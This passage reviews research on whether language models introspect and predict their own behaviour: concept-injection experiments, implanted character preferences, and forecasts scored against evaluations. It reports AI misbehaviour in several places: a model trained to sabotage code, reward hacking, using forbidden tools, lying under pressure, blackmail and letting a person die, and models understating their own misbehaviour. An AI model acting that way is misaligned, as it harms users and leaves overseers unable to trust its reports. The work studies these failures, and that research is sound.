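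Written reasoning may help with this problem. When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, without the early slump. Text that a model writes re-enters the network at the first layer, so a preference stored in layers too late for a direct report could still reach the report through the written reasoning. Alternatively, the model might imagine a few choices and infer the preference weights from them, as an outsider would. The experiment covered a single training run and can't distinguish between the two explanations.

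### Shared causes

To look for the shared causes that a grounded report should have, Atkinson and colleagues trained small adapters in pairs, one on top of the early copy and one on top of the later copy. Both adapters in each pair learned the same new character from the same examples. The researchers kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the one on the later copy reported accurately.

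They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. They compared the two lists of contributions with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 when the lists are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Contributions to reporting peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to choosing also peaked there in the accurate reporters, but at layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

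These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also tested them directly. They ranked the parts of an adapter by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

The method doesn't yet work as a lie detector for a single model, because scores varied widely among the accurate reporters and some overlapped with those of the inaccurate ones. The comparison is also confounded, because every accurate adapter was on the later copy and every inaccurate one was on the early copy, and the two copies may differ in other ways. To avoid this, the researchers compared 100 characters within the early copy alone. Reports tended to be more accurate for characters whose choices and reports shared more of the network, but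 the correlation was only 0.20, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

### One direction for choosing and describing

Reporting simpler tendencies requires changing much less of the network. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of Betley and colleagues' experiments, in which models learned from examples to take risky bets, write insecure code, or manoeuvre a user into saying a secret word. They trained a rank-1 adapter in a single layer, which can only add multiples of one fixed direction to the activations. With this adapter, the risk-taking model described itself correctly every time. The insecure-code model did so in 85% of its answers, compared with 82% for a far larger adapter spread over every layer. For the secret words, the small adapter did somewhat worse than the large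 one.

Adding a constant vector to the activations, without an adapter, worked about as well. The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and removing one direction from the other vector hardly changed the self-descriptions. Bozoukov and colleagues found no general direction for self-knowledge that worked for both tendencies.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) clarify what such a vector does. They trained Gemma 3 12B to make safe choices, extracted the direction that the training had added, and looked up which words it made more likely. The top ten included "cautious", "lowering", words for "reduce" in several languages, and "clarinet". They suggest that the network already has a concept of caution that many of its circuits use, and that training pushes the activations towards it. This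 makes the model pick the safer option, and also makes "safe" a likely answer when someone asks what it prefers.

Lindsey takes this result to suggest that models' awareness of their tendencies comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. The choice and the self-description do share a cause, so the report is grounded. But a push towards caution could make the model use cautious words about anything, much as stimulating the right neurons could make a model say that it is thinking about love. Researchers could test this by asking the same model whether a typical investor prefers risk or safety. If that answer shifted as much as the model's answer about itself, the report would reflect a general push towards one concept rather than knowledge of the model's own tendency.

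A single push can't explain the experiments with Macbeth and the other characters, because those models have to retrieve different numbers for different names, and there are 500 separate preference weights. Wang and colleagues found a related mechanism for facts about cities under code names. Adding a vector only at the code name was enough for the model to identify the city. Characters' names might carry their preferences in a similar way, but that is a guess.

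### Is the report a stored description?

Fine-tuning might teach a model both a tendency to choose high ceilings for Macbeth and a separate fact, "Macbeth likes high ceilings". The model could then answer questions by retrieving the fact, without drawing on whatever produces its choices. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, use "causal bypassing" for accurate reports produced this way. In their example, a model trained to take risks also stores the statement "I am risk-seeking", which would stay the same even if its tendency to take risks changed.

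Singh and colleagues regard Plunkett and colleagues' study as the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, but they think the models' training may have instilled accurate reporting as a side effect. Plunkett and colleagues also allow for this and don't claim that their models introspected.

Atkinson and colleagues' results make it less likely that choices and reports rely on separate records, at least in the models that reported accurately. If the records were separate, the parts of the model that matter for one task should be of little use for the other, as was the case in the models that reported inaccurately. The overlap in the accurate models is compatible with a single record used for both tasks. In that case, the model retrieves a stored description when it reports, but the same description also drives its choices, so editing it would change both. Such a report is grounded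 even though the model never observes itself making a decision.

Whether that is enough depends on what a developer wants from the report. With a single record, the report would still match the model's choices after further training changes the preference, but it might not match them when the situation changes the preference. Suppose a prompt adds that Macbeth needs the condo for only one week, and the model now chooses as if ceilings hardly matter. A report retrieved from the record would still give ceilings +100, while a report that drew on the decision process would give a lower number. Morris and Plunkett worry about this kind of failure because training can't store a description for every situation. Researchers could test for it by adding such details to the prompts and estimating the preference weights again.

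Singh and colleagues also point out that anyone who can sample the model's choices can estimate these preferences, which is how the researchers know whether a report is right. Self-report takes less computation, since one short answer replaces dozens of choices. Under Song and colleagues' definition, which limits how much computation an outsider can use, this could count as privileged access, but only if the report were more accurate than an estimate from a similarly small sample of choices. Plunkett and colleagues did not make that comparison.

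### Macbeth's preferences or the assistant's?

The other main objection is that a model reporting Macbeth's taste in condos is describing Macbeth rather than itself. People can describe a character in a novel accurately without knowing much about themselves. On this view, the model has learned facts about 100 fictional people from examples of their behaviour, and its reports show only that it can put those facts into words.

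The objection is partly right, but it separates the character from the model too sharply. No book describes what this Macbeth thinks of ceilings. The only fact about his preference is how the fine-tuned model chooses when it plays him, which is a disposition of the model under a particular prompt. If Marks and colleagues are right about post-training, the assistant is also a character.

Some evidence suggests that a model uses partly the same mechanisms to choose for different characters. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B prefers as the ordinary assistant. They then tested it while the model played other characters, including an evil one whose preferences correlated with the assistant's at −0.15. The probe's predictions correlated with the evil character's preferences at +0.24,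 which would not be expected if the probe had learned only what the assistant likes. Pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction also changed what every character chose. Across six characters, the chance of choosing a given task rose from about 5% when the push was strongly against it to about 95% when the push was strongly in favour.

The sharing is incomplete, since probes remained biased towards the character they were trained on. Gilg and colleagues' results also concern how a model chooses rather than how it describes its preferences. A model could use the same mechanisms to choose for Macbeth and for the assistant but be able to describe only Macbeth's preferences.

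Babu and colleagues found the same kind of difference between preferences assigned to models and preferences they already had. They gave three models short policies, such as favouring caution and human oversight, and asked each model to describe itself while following one. When a second model read the description, its choices moved towards the first model's by 0.185 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly as far as when it read the policy itself (0.198). Descriptions written without a policy did not, on average, bring the two models' choices closer together. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a model with a policy in its prompt can paraphrase it, and the second model's choices could shift further when the policy was unusual. But the result fits with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' direct reports of their own untrained tendencies barely correlate with their behaviour (0.04).

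Implanted preferences may be easier to report than an assistant's own dispositions. Macbeth's preferences about condos follow an exact formula with five terms, and the model has seen them applied consistently in dozens of choices. An assistant's caution or candour has no such formula and may vary with wording and context. Post-training also teaches the model flattering answers about the assistant's character, but not about Macbeth's preferences.

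Betley and colleagues' risk-taking models answered as themselves, without a character in the prompt, but they reported only a broad tendency that a push towards one concept could explain. A stricter experiment would implant random preference weights in the assistant itself, on matters such as how much it values candour over tact. In about half of the cases, the random preference would contradict what the assistant normally says about itself, so its report could match its choices or its usual answer, but not both.

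## Noticing internal states as they occur

Some of what a model can report, such as Macbeth's taste in condos, is stored in its weights before anyone asks. It is harder to test whether a model can report what it is computing at a given moment, because researchers rarely know the right answer. In 2025 Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, got around this problem with a method called concept injection. He put a concept of his choosing into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

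### How concept injection works

An experiment with the word "bread" has four steps:

1. The researcher asks the model to talk about bread and records its activations at one layer just before it replies. Subtracting the average activations for many other words leaves a list of numbers, v, that is specific to bread.
2. In a new conversation, the researcher tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its neural network and will do so in half of the trials.
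3. He asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. In the injection trials, a program adds v to the model's activations while the model reads the question and writes its answer. In the control trials, it adds nothing.

The fourth step changes each activation h at the chosen layer to

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. If α is too small, the injection has no visible effect. If it is too large, the model talks about nothing but bread, or writes gibberish.

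The prompt is the same in injection and control trials, so the model can't use it to tell whether a word has been injected or which one. A model that answered "yes" at random would do so equally often in both. Even if it knew Lindsey's list of 50 words, it would guess the right one only 2% of the time. But an injection could make the model mention bread, and the model could then infer from its own reply that bread was the injected word. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model wrote coherently, named the concept correctly and, before mentioning the concept, said that it had noticed something.

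### What Claude reported

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. The publicly released models made no false claims in 100 control trials. With so few trials, the true rate of false claims could be as high as 3%, which is still far below the 20% success rate.

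Lindsey checked two simpler explanations. One is that an injection makes a model answer "yes" to anything. He injected the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and it did not answer "yes" more often. The other is that an injection pushes the model to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to bring it up. So he told the model to name any concept if it detected nothing, which gave it another way to mention bread. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

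In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. In another, it began a denial, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and then changed its answer to yes, apparently because it had read its own output. The model also did much worse without an explanation of the set-up. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

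Opus 4.1 sometimes reported a thought even when the injected vector had no particular meaning. It did so in 9 of 100 trials with random vectors, though only when they were injected at a much greater strength. Reversing the sign of a concept's vector worked about as well as injecting the concept itself, and the model then named things such as mirrors and Pennsylvania, with no visible pattern. In these trials, it may have detected that its state was unusual and made up the thought it reported.

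### Thoughts, text and intentions

An injection might also make a model process the prompt as if it contained an extra word. To test this, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while the model read a sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. At moderate strengths, Opus 4.1 could often do both correctly, so the injection had not simply overwritten the model's representation of the sentence.

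Another test concerns intentions. The researcher shows the model a sentence, asks for the first word that comes to mind, and then writes "bread" as the model's answer (a prefilled answer). When asked whether it meant to say that, the model usually calls it an accident. But if the researcher injects "bread" into the activations for the original sentence, the model more often says it meant the word and makes up a reason for it. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the prefilled answer, doesn't have this effect.

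The model's answer about its intention therefore depends on its earlier activations as well as on the text. Lindsey suggests that the model uses a stored representation of what it was about to say. It might instead work out whether "bread" was a likely reply to that sentence, using activations that now make the sentence seem related to bread. That would produce the same answers without any memory of an intention. The test worked best just over halfway through the network, at a different layer from the other tests, so it probably measures a different ability.

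### More than a yes?

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found stronger signs that injections make models say yes too readily. Without an injection, the model favoured "no" over "yes" by about 52 to 1. Injections shifted these odds towards "yes" on all yes-or-no questions, regardless of topic, and this shift explained all of the model's apparent success at detecting injections.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Injections had little effect on the models' answers to plain factual questions, but Qwen said yes to some absurd questions that resembled the injection prompt. At one setting, it reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and it agreed in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.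 At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

At the best layers, Qwen still answered yes more often to the question about its own injected thoughts than to any of the control questions. Only that difference is evidence of introspection. Detection rates from studies without such controls are probably too high, at least for open models.

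### Detection without identification

At their best layers, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 53.9% of usable replies and Llama in 31.7%, and neither did so in the control trials. But the share of replies naming the right concept never exceeded 13.9% for Qwen or 12.9% for Llama. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

When the models guessed wrong, they mostly named common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. If they had partial access to the injected concept, their mistakes should resemble it, such as "boat" for "ocean". Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones took between 15 and 43 words, depending on the layer injected. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, Qwen detected injections about as often as when the injection continued.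 But with injections at the middle and later layers, it mentioned the right concept much less often.

They conclude that the models detect something unusual but can't identify it, and that when an injection continues during the reply, it sometimes causes the model to write the right word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may have a real signal that something happened and then invent an explanation for it.

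A model can also name a concept without detecting anything. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), researchers wrote all of the model's answer except the concept word, including the claim to have detected a thought. The injected concept was the top prediction in 93 of 99 cases for one model and 49 of 101 for another. The researchers caution that this doesn't show spontaneous detection. Injecting a concept makes its own word more likely, so a correct name is weak evidence that the model detected anything.

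Strict scoring can remove the effect. Lederman and Mahowald told their grader, another language model, to be lenient about what counted as the right concept. The post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no success by Lindsey's criterion on one of the two models they tested.

### Signals that don't reach the answer

A model may also detect more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it read the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. To answer correctly, the model had to use traces of the injection in the stored activations for the earlier text. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to "yes" instead of collecting replies.

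With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so the model's replies alone suggested that it noticed nothing. The researchers then used the logit lens, which applies the network's final word-predicting step to an earlier layer to see which word would be predicted from that layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

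The probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included a summary of Lindsey's findings and a document explaining how a model could draw on its earlier internal states. The false-positive rate rose only to 0.8%.

Other results suggest that the model did not need accurate information about itself. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues averaged the success rates with and without an injection to calculate accuracy, so chance is 50%. Accuracy was 70% with the document when the rest of the prompt described the injection correctly. It was 84% when the prompt falsely stated that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights. It was also 84% with a vague question about whether any concept seemed especially salient, padded with meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

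Injections hardly affected the model's answers to easy factual questions, but they did affect its answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, its answers to the confusing questions shifted more than its answers about injection. Some of the apparent detection may therefore be a general effect of injection on uncertain answers.

The late layers also carried information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Under the best prompt, these layers correctly indicated "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that a concept can leave traces without the network recognising them as signs of an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

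To explain why a network would suppress a correct answer, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite work by Macar and colleagues on Gemma 3 27B. Macar and colleagues found that part of the network produces "no" unless earlier signals of an injection switch it off. When they removed a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false-positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. They found no detection ability in the model before post-training, and none of the base models Lindsey tested had a detection rate above its false-positive rate. Post-training thus seems to give models the ability to detect injections and also teach them to deny what they detect.

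### Strange prompts and strange activations

Singh and colleagues asked whether models detect that someone altered their activations or only that their state is unusual. In Lindsey's experiment, both were true in exactly the same trials, so a model that can detect only unusual states would get a perfect score. To separate the two possibilities, they added trials with no injection but with a strange instruction in the prompt, such as telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it.

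Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original test, detecting a fair share of injections with few false positives. Both also reported injected thoughts in many trials with a strange prompt. When the researchers let them choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, Llama performed near chance and tended to choose "injection", while Qwen tended to choose "neither".

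These results undermine the claim that the models can tell when someone has altered their activations, but they don't show that the models have no access to their own states. A strange prompt also changes the activations, and a model could correctly detect that a concept dominates its processing without identifying its source. Singh and colleagues make the same point, and think models could probably learn with training to distinguish a strange prompt from altered activations. They did not test Claude, because the models Lindsey used are not available to outsiders.

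They also re-examined experiments in which models label their own activations. In a 2025 study by Ji-An and colleagues, a model read sentences about right and wrong actions, each with a label of 0 or 1 calculated from the model's own activations. It then had to predict the label of a new sentence. Even without access to those activations, the model could succeed by noticing that the kind actions have one label and the cruel ones the other.

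Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only the input words, as represented before the network's first layer. When the labels came from the main pattern of variation in the activations, these classifiers did at least as well as the models. For labels from a probe for moral wrongness, the researchers retrained the probe on shuffled data so that its labels no longer tracked morality. The models' accuracy then fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

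The same problem affects a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who asked models to predict how strongly they held a belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, after reading that the capital was Rome. Llama-3-70B chose the right one of three possible answers 46% of the time. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time.

Failure on the shuffled labels is weaker evidence against privileged access than the classifiers' success. Even a system with some access to its own activations might be unable to work out an arbitrary direction among thousands of dimensions from a list of examples. But since the classifiers do equally well from the input alone, the original successes give no reason to believe in privileged access.

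### Where the dispute stands

Shiller reran the main injection experiments on a wide range of models and published the results on 4 December 2026. He also examined how much models' trained habit of denying mental states affects their answers. He thinks factors other than introspection can explain much of the apparent success and generally weaken the case for introspection. He doesn't consider the question settled, because the models most likely to introspect belong to companies, and outsiders can't examine them. But he argues that if open models produce similar results without introspecting, the companies' researchers need to show that their models are different.

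That seems right for the strong claim that models monitor their own processing. A weaker claim still holds, which is that some models' answers depend on a change in their activations that nobody could infer from the prompt. Lindsey's results on Claude are still the best evidence for this, because they combine correct naming with no false positives and no general tendency to say yes. Singh and colleagues point out that, by detection rate alone, Llama-3.1-70B would be substantially better at introspection than Claude, which suggests that the rate also measures something else.

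### Patterns that Claude can report

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a search for the internal states that Claude can put into words. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, the researchers found the activation pattern that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. They call the set of these patterns the J-space. Only a few dozen concepts are active in it at any moment, and they make up under 10% of the network's activity. The work draws on a theory of human consciousness in which information becomes reportable when the brain broadcasts it widely. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop that theory, note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the patterns lie in a band of intermediate layers.

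When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, the pattern for "soccer" was active before it answered. When they replaced this pattern with an equally strong one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. Claude also reported a thought about lightning when they injected the pattern for "lightning". These two results are limited evidence that Claude notices its internal states, because the researchers had selected the patterns for how strongly they make Claude say the words.

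Other results follow less directly from how the researchers chose the patterns. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it activates the pattern for "spider" and answers 8. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to match. Claude therefore also reasons with the states it can report, as a grounded report requires.

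Claude can control some of these patterns. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the pattern for "orange" became active. Lindsey had found a similar effect with aquariums. In both cases, though, the prompt names the concept, which may be enough to activate it.

Aoki and colleagues removed that cue. They had four open models repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and gave each repetition a score based on a hidden property of the activations, such as how positive they were. The models had to raise the score without knowing what it measured. Some effects were statistically significant, but small and inconsistent. In the sentiment test, the activations became more positive even when the scores were random.

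Most of what Claude does happens outside the J-space. When Anthropic's researchers deleted its contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared. In another test, they gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The method captures only concepts that a single token can express, so Claude may have other reportable states that the researchers missed.

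### From passing states to values

Altering the pattern made Claude give a false report about the passage but did not affect a well-practised skill. A habit such as giving in to pushback might work the same way. If so, a model could accurately report everything in its J-space and still be wrong about how it behaves.

An injected concept also differs greatly from a value, because it is a temporary activation that is either present in a trial or absent. A disposition lies in the weights and shows only across many contexts. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that how often a model acts on a disposition does not appear in any single forward pass. For example, if a model gives in to 30% of objections, its activations while it responds to one objection may contain whatever decides that case but nothing about the others.

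Being able to notice unusual states wouldn't help a model much in recognizing its own habits, because those are part of its normal state. A model might notice flattery that someone injected into a conversation but miss a habit of flattery it learned in training. Getting better at detecting injections also may not improve other kinds of self-knowledge. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small model to detect every injection and name 84% of the concepts, but found only limited transfer to other tasks.

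Some dispositions are detectable in the activations. Bozoukov and colleagues made a model both take risks and call itself risk-seeking by adding one constant vector, in effect an injection that never stops. Anthropic's researchers examined a model whose training had led it to sabotage code. As it began to reply to ordinary coding requests, "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" were active in its J-space, even where the code looked unremarkable. But the researchers read these words directly from the activations, and the model might still deny sabotaging code if asked. The words also don't indicate how often it does so, or when.

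An experiment connecting the two kinds of self-knowledge would have to change a disposition by a known amount and show that the model's report changes with it. Researchers could train copies of an assistant to give in to 10%, 30% or 60% of users' objections, using only example conversations that never describe the habit. They would ask each copy for its rate in a new conversation without objections, so that it couldn't infer the answer from its own replies. If the reports matched the actual rates, the researchers would look for the internal state that carries the tendency and weaken it in the 60% copy until its measured rate fell to 30%. If that copy's report is grounded in the internal state, the rate it reports should fall by about as much.

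The copy's estimate for AI assistants in general should stay the same. If that estimate also fell, the change might only have made the model more likely to use certain words. A prompt that calls the assistant stubborn without changing its behaviour shouldn't change the report either. The report would also have to reflect differences between situations. If the model gives in to every doctor and never to a nurse, an accurate average of 30% is of little use to a hospital.

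## Forecasting behaviour in situations not yet tested

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can tell which situations they are likely to go wrong in. They measured models' behaviour in nine evaluations, asked the models to forecast it, and compared those forecasts with ones made without any knowledge of the particular model.

### Conditions and rates

Each evaluation consists of conditions, which are variants of one kind of situation, and each condition has a rate, which is how often the model shows the tested behaviour. The sycophancy test measures how often a model abandons correct answers under pushback. Its conditions are the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam, with 20 questions in each. A model that answered 12 law questions correctly and then abandoned 3 of those answers would have a rate of 25% for law.

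Two other tests use the same exam. One measures how many questions the model gets right. The other measures reward hacking, which means collecting points in a way the task's designer didn't intend. It shows the model how many points each option earns, and sometimes an option the model believes is wrong earns the most.

The remaining tests cover more serious conduct:

- whether an applicant's age, sex or race changes the model's decisions about loans, jobs and parole
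- whether the model contradicts something it believes when its instructions press it to
- whether an agent under growing pressure uses a forbidden tool that would get the job done
- how often an airline's customer-service agent breaks company policy for a persistent customer, and, as a separate test, how often it hands the customer to a human
- whether an agent blackmails someone, leaks documents or lets a person die when its goals are under threat

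The researchers tested six small or mid-sized models and three larger ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each larger model with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in all. They scored each forecast by its correlation with the measured rates across conditions, or as zero if it gave the same number for every condition.

### The limits of measurement

Even a perfect forecaster would not achieve a correlation of 1, because the measured rates are uncertain. If a model's true rate for law is 25%, the rate measured from 12 answers will typically be off by about 12 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, c, for each model on each test, which is the correlation that someone who knew the true rates would achieve.

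To find the ceiling, the researchers simulated measuring the model twice and correlated the two sets of results. The ceiling is the square root of that correlation, because both simulated sets contain noise, whereas a perfect forecast would contain none. If the two sets correlate at 0.81, the ceiling is 0.9. The researchers excluded a model from any test where its two sets correlated below 0.5, because chance would then account for more of the differences between conditions than the model's behaviour would.

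Blandfort and Pawar also had to avoid overstating how well their methods worked, because someone who tries many wordings of a question and reports the best one will usually find some apparent self-knowledge. They chose their wordings and settings on one part of the conditions, such as 34 of the exam subjects, and set the rest aside as a frozen test split. They wrote down thirteen expected results before scoring that split, and scored it once. Nine results came out as expected, one partly did, and three did not. In one of the three failures, models had seemed to know something particular about themselves in two of the tests on the first part of the data, but this advantage disappeared on the frozen split.

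### Llama and the outsiders

The results for Llama-3.3-70B show why the comparison forecasts matter. The model forecast 0% for every subject and scored zero. It did better when the researchers showed it the exact questions and the user's objections and asked it to predict its reaction to each, with a correlation of 0.20 between its forecasts and its measured rates.

But the other models' average rates in the same subjects correlated with Llama's at 0.37, so Llama tends to give way in the subjects where most models do. This prediction can be made without asking Llama anything.

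Blandfort and Pawar used four comparisons of this kind. They asked the same model the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". They checked other models' forecasts about themselves against this model's behaviour. They gave an outside analyst, the older Claude Sonnet 4, a model's measured rates on some conditions and asked it to forecast the others. The fourth comparison used the average measured behaviour of the other models as the forecast. A model's self-report would be evidence of private information only if it was more accurate than the comparisons that had the same material to work from.

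### How much is there to know?

A model can't show special knowledge of itself on a test where all models behave alike. To estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own, the researchers calculated

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²,

where r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the others. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that one list accounts for in the other, and dividing by c first corrects for measurement noise.

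For Llama's sycophancy, r_pool is 0.37. If the noise ceiling were 0.9, an assumed figure, the share would be

1 − (0.37 / 0.9)² = 1 − 0.17 = 0.83.

About 83% of the reliable differences between subjects would then be specific to Llama. That share is unusually high, since the average r_pool for sycophancy was 0.67, which gives a share of 45% with the same ceiling.

The estimated shares ranged from about 4% for exam accuracy, where models largely agree on which subjects are hard, to about 97% for breaking the airline's policy. A poor self-forecast of exam accuracy is weak evidence against self-knowledge, because little about a model's accuracy was particular to that model. Much more of the behaviour on the airline test was particular to each model, but self-reports correlated with behaviour at only 0.01. These shares are upper limits, because a model may have stable peculiarities that it could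 not put into words. The airline estimate also rests on only seven conditions in the frozen split, so the ranking of the tests is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### What the forecasts were worth

Averaged over models and tests, the forecasts scored as follows:

| Source of the forecast | Information supplied | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | +0.04 |
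| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own measured rates elsewhere | +0.19 |
| Outside analyst | The same measured rates | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself | Exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | Exact test questions | +0.35 |
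| Average measured behaviour of other models | None from the model | +0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking the model what "you" would do did not. When the exact questions were shown, the difference between the self-forecast and the generic forecast was −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.03), so any advantage from asking about the model itself is small.

Two rows of the table make self-reports look worse than they are. The +0.35 figure is an average of several models' answers, which usually cancels some of their individual mistakes. Pairing single forecasters with single targets gives a fairer comparison. A model's forecasts correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with another model's, so its advantage in predicting itself was 0.02.

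Computing the +0.53 figure requires measurements of other models under the same conditions. A developer may have such data for older models, but not for a truly new situation. Blandfort and Pawar use the other models' average to separate shared behaviour from behaviour specific to one model, and don't require self-reports to beat it.

### Could the model be consulting itself anyway?

A model asked what a typical assistant would do might imagine its own response and report that. Its answers would then be as accurate as when it is asked about itself, because both would draw on the same private information. This is a serious objection, and the equal scores don't rule it out.

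Blandfort and Pawar found signs of such a process in their preliminary data. They showed models the exact exam questions and asked how named models would do on them. Each model's forecasts about other models matched its own accuracy (0.28) better than the other models' accuracy (0.21). Apparently, a model starts working out its own answer when it reads a question, and this affects its forecast, whichever model the forecast is about. This resembles the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed for single prompts.

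On the frozen split, though, a model's answers fit its own behaviour barely better than they fit other models' behaviour. The difference would be much larger if the process were important. Even for exam accuracy, which had looked like the best case, the correlation was 0.43 with the model's own behaviour and 0.40 with that of other models.

Another check compares a model's prediction about itself with its prediction about AI agents in general. Suppose a model predicts that it would give in to 40% of objections in law but that AI agents in general would give in to 20%. If the 20-point difference reflects self-knowledge, the model should give in more often in law than other models do. The researchers tested this with four pairs of questions and found no correlation distinguishable from zero, the largest being 0.05.

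The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, may have scored better simply because it is better at reading tables of results. To control for this skill, Blandfort and Pawar gave each of the six smaller models its own record and the records of the other five. On average, the models forecast about equally well from their own record (0.24) and from another model's (0.25). A record of past behaviour therefore helps other models forecast a model's behaviour as much as it helps the model itself.

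The most likely explanation is that models have learned from their training text how AI assistants tend to behave. Different models' self-reports are very similar. On the discrimination test, two models' self-reports correlated at 0.74 on average, but a model's self-reports correlated with its own behaviour at only 0.35. Both figures come from preliminary data on the smaller models. On the forbidden-tool test, every model gave a flat denial.

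### The flattering shift

The models predicted less misbehaviour when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, forecasts based on a description were 15 percentage points lower for "you". When the models could see the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, the models rated themselves 7 points higher than agents in general, so they were not just giving low numbers whenever they were asked about themselves.

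The next table gives the average error, in percentage points, of the forecasts based on a description. A negative number means the models predicted too little misbehaviour.

| Behaviour | Asked about "you" | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking the airline's policy | −12 | −5 |
| Using a forbidden tool | −42 | −35 |
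| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaks and lethal inaction | −33 | −17 |

For reward hacking, the models' lower forecasts about themselves were nearly right on average, while their forecasts about other agents were far too pessimistic. Across all the tests, asking about a generic agent instead of "you" removes most of the tendency to understate, but it doesn't make individual forecasts more accurate. The typical error was 25 points for "you" and 27 for agents in general.

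The wording of a question seems to change what kind of answer a model gives. In preliminary data, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the researchers changed only the subject of the question. A model asked "would you" often states a policy, such as "I would not", which may be sincere but still predict its behaviour poorly. When asked how many of 100 typical assistants would do the same thing, it estimates a frequency.

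Models predicted less misbehaviour from themselves when the question described it explicitly. When the question defined reward hacking as picking a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 44% to 8%. In the blackmail and lethal inaction scenarios, most forecasts were close to 0% even though the models could read the full instructions and emails. Some models' actual rates in the lethal scenario were as high as 85%.

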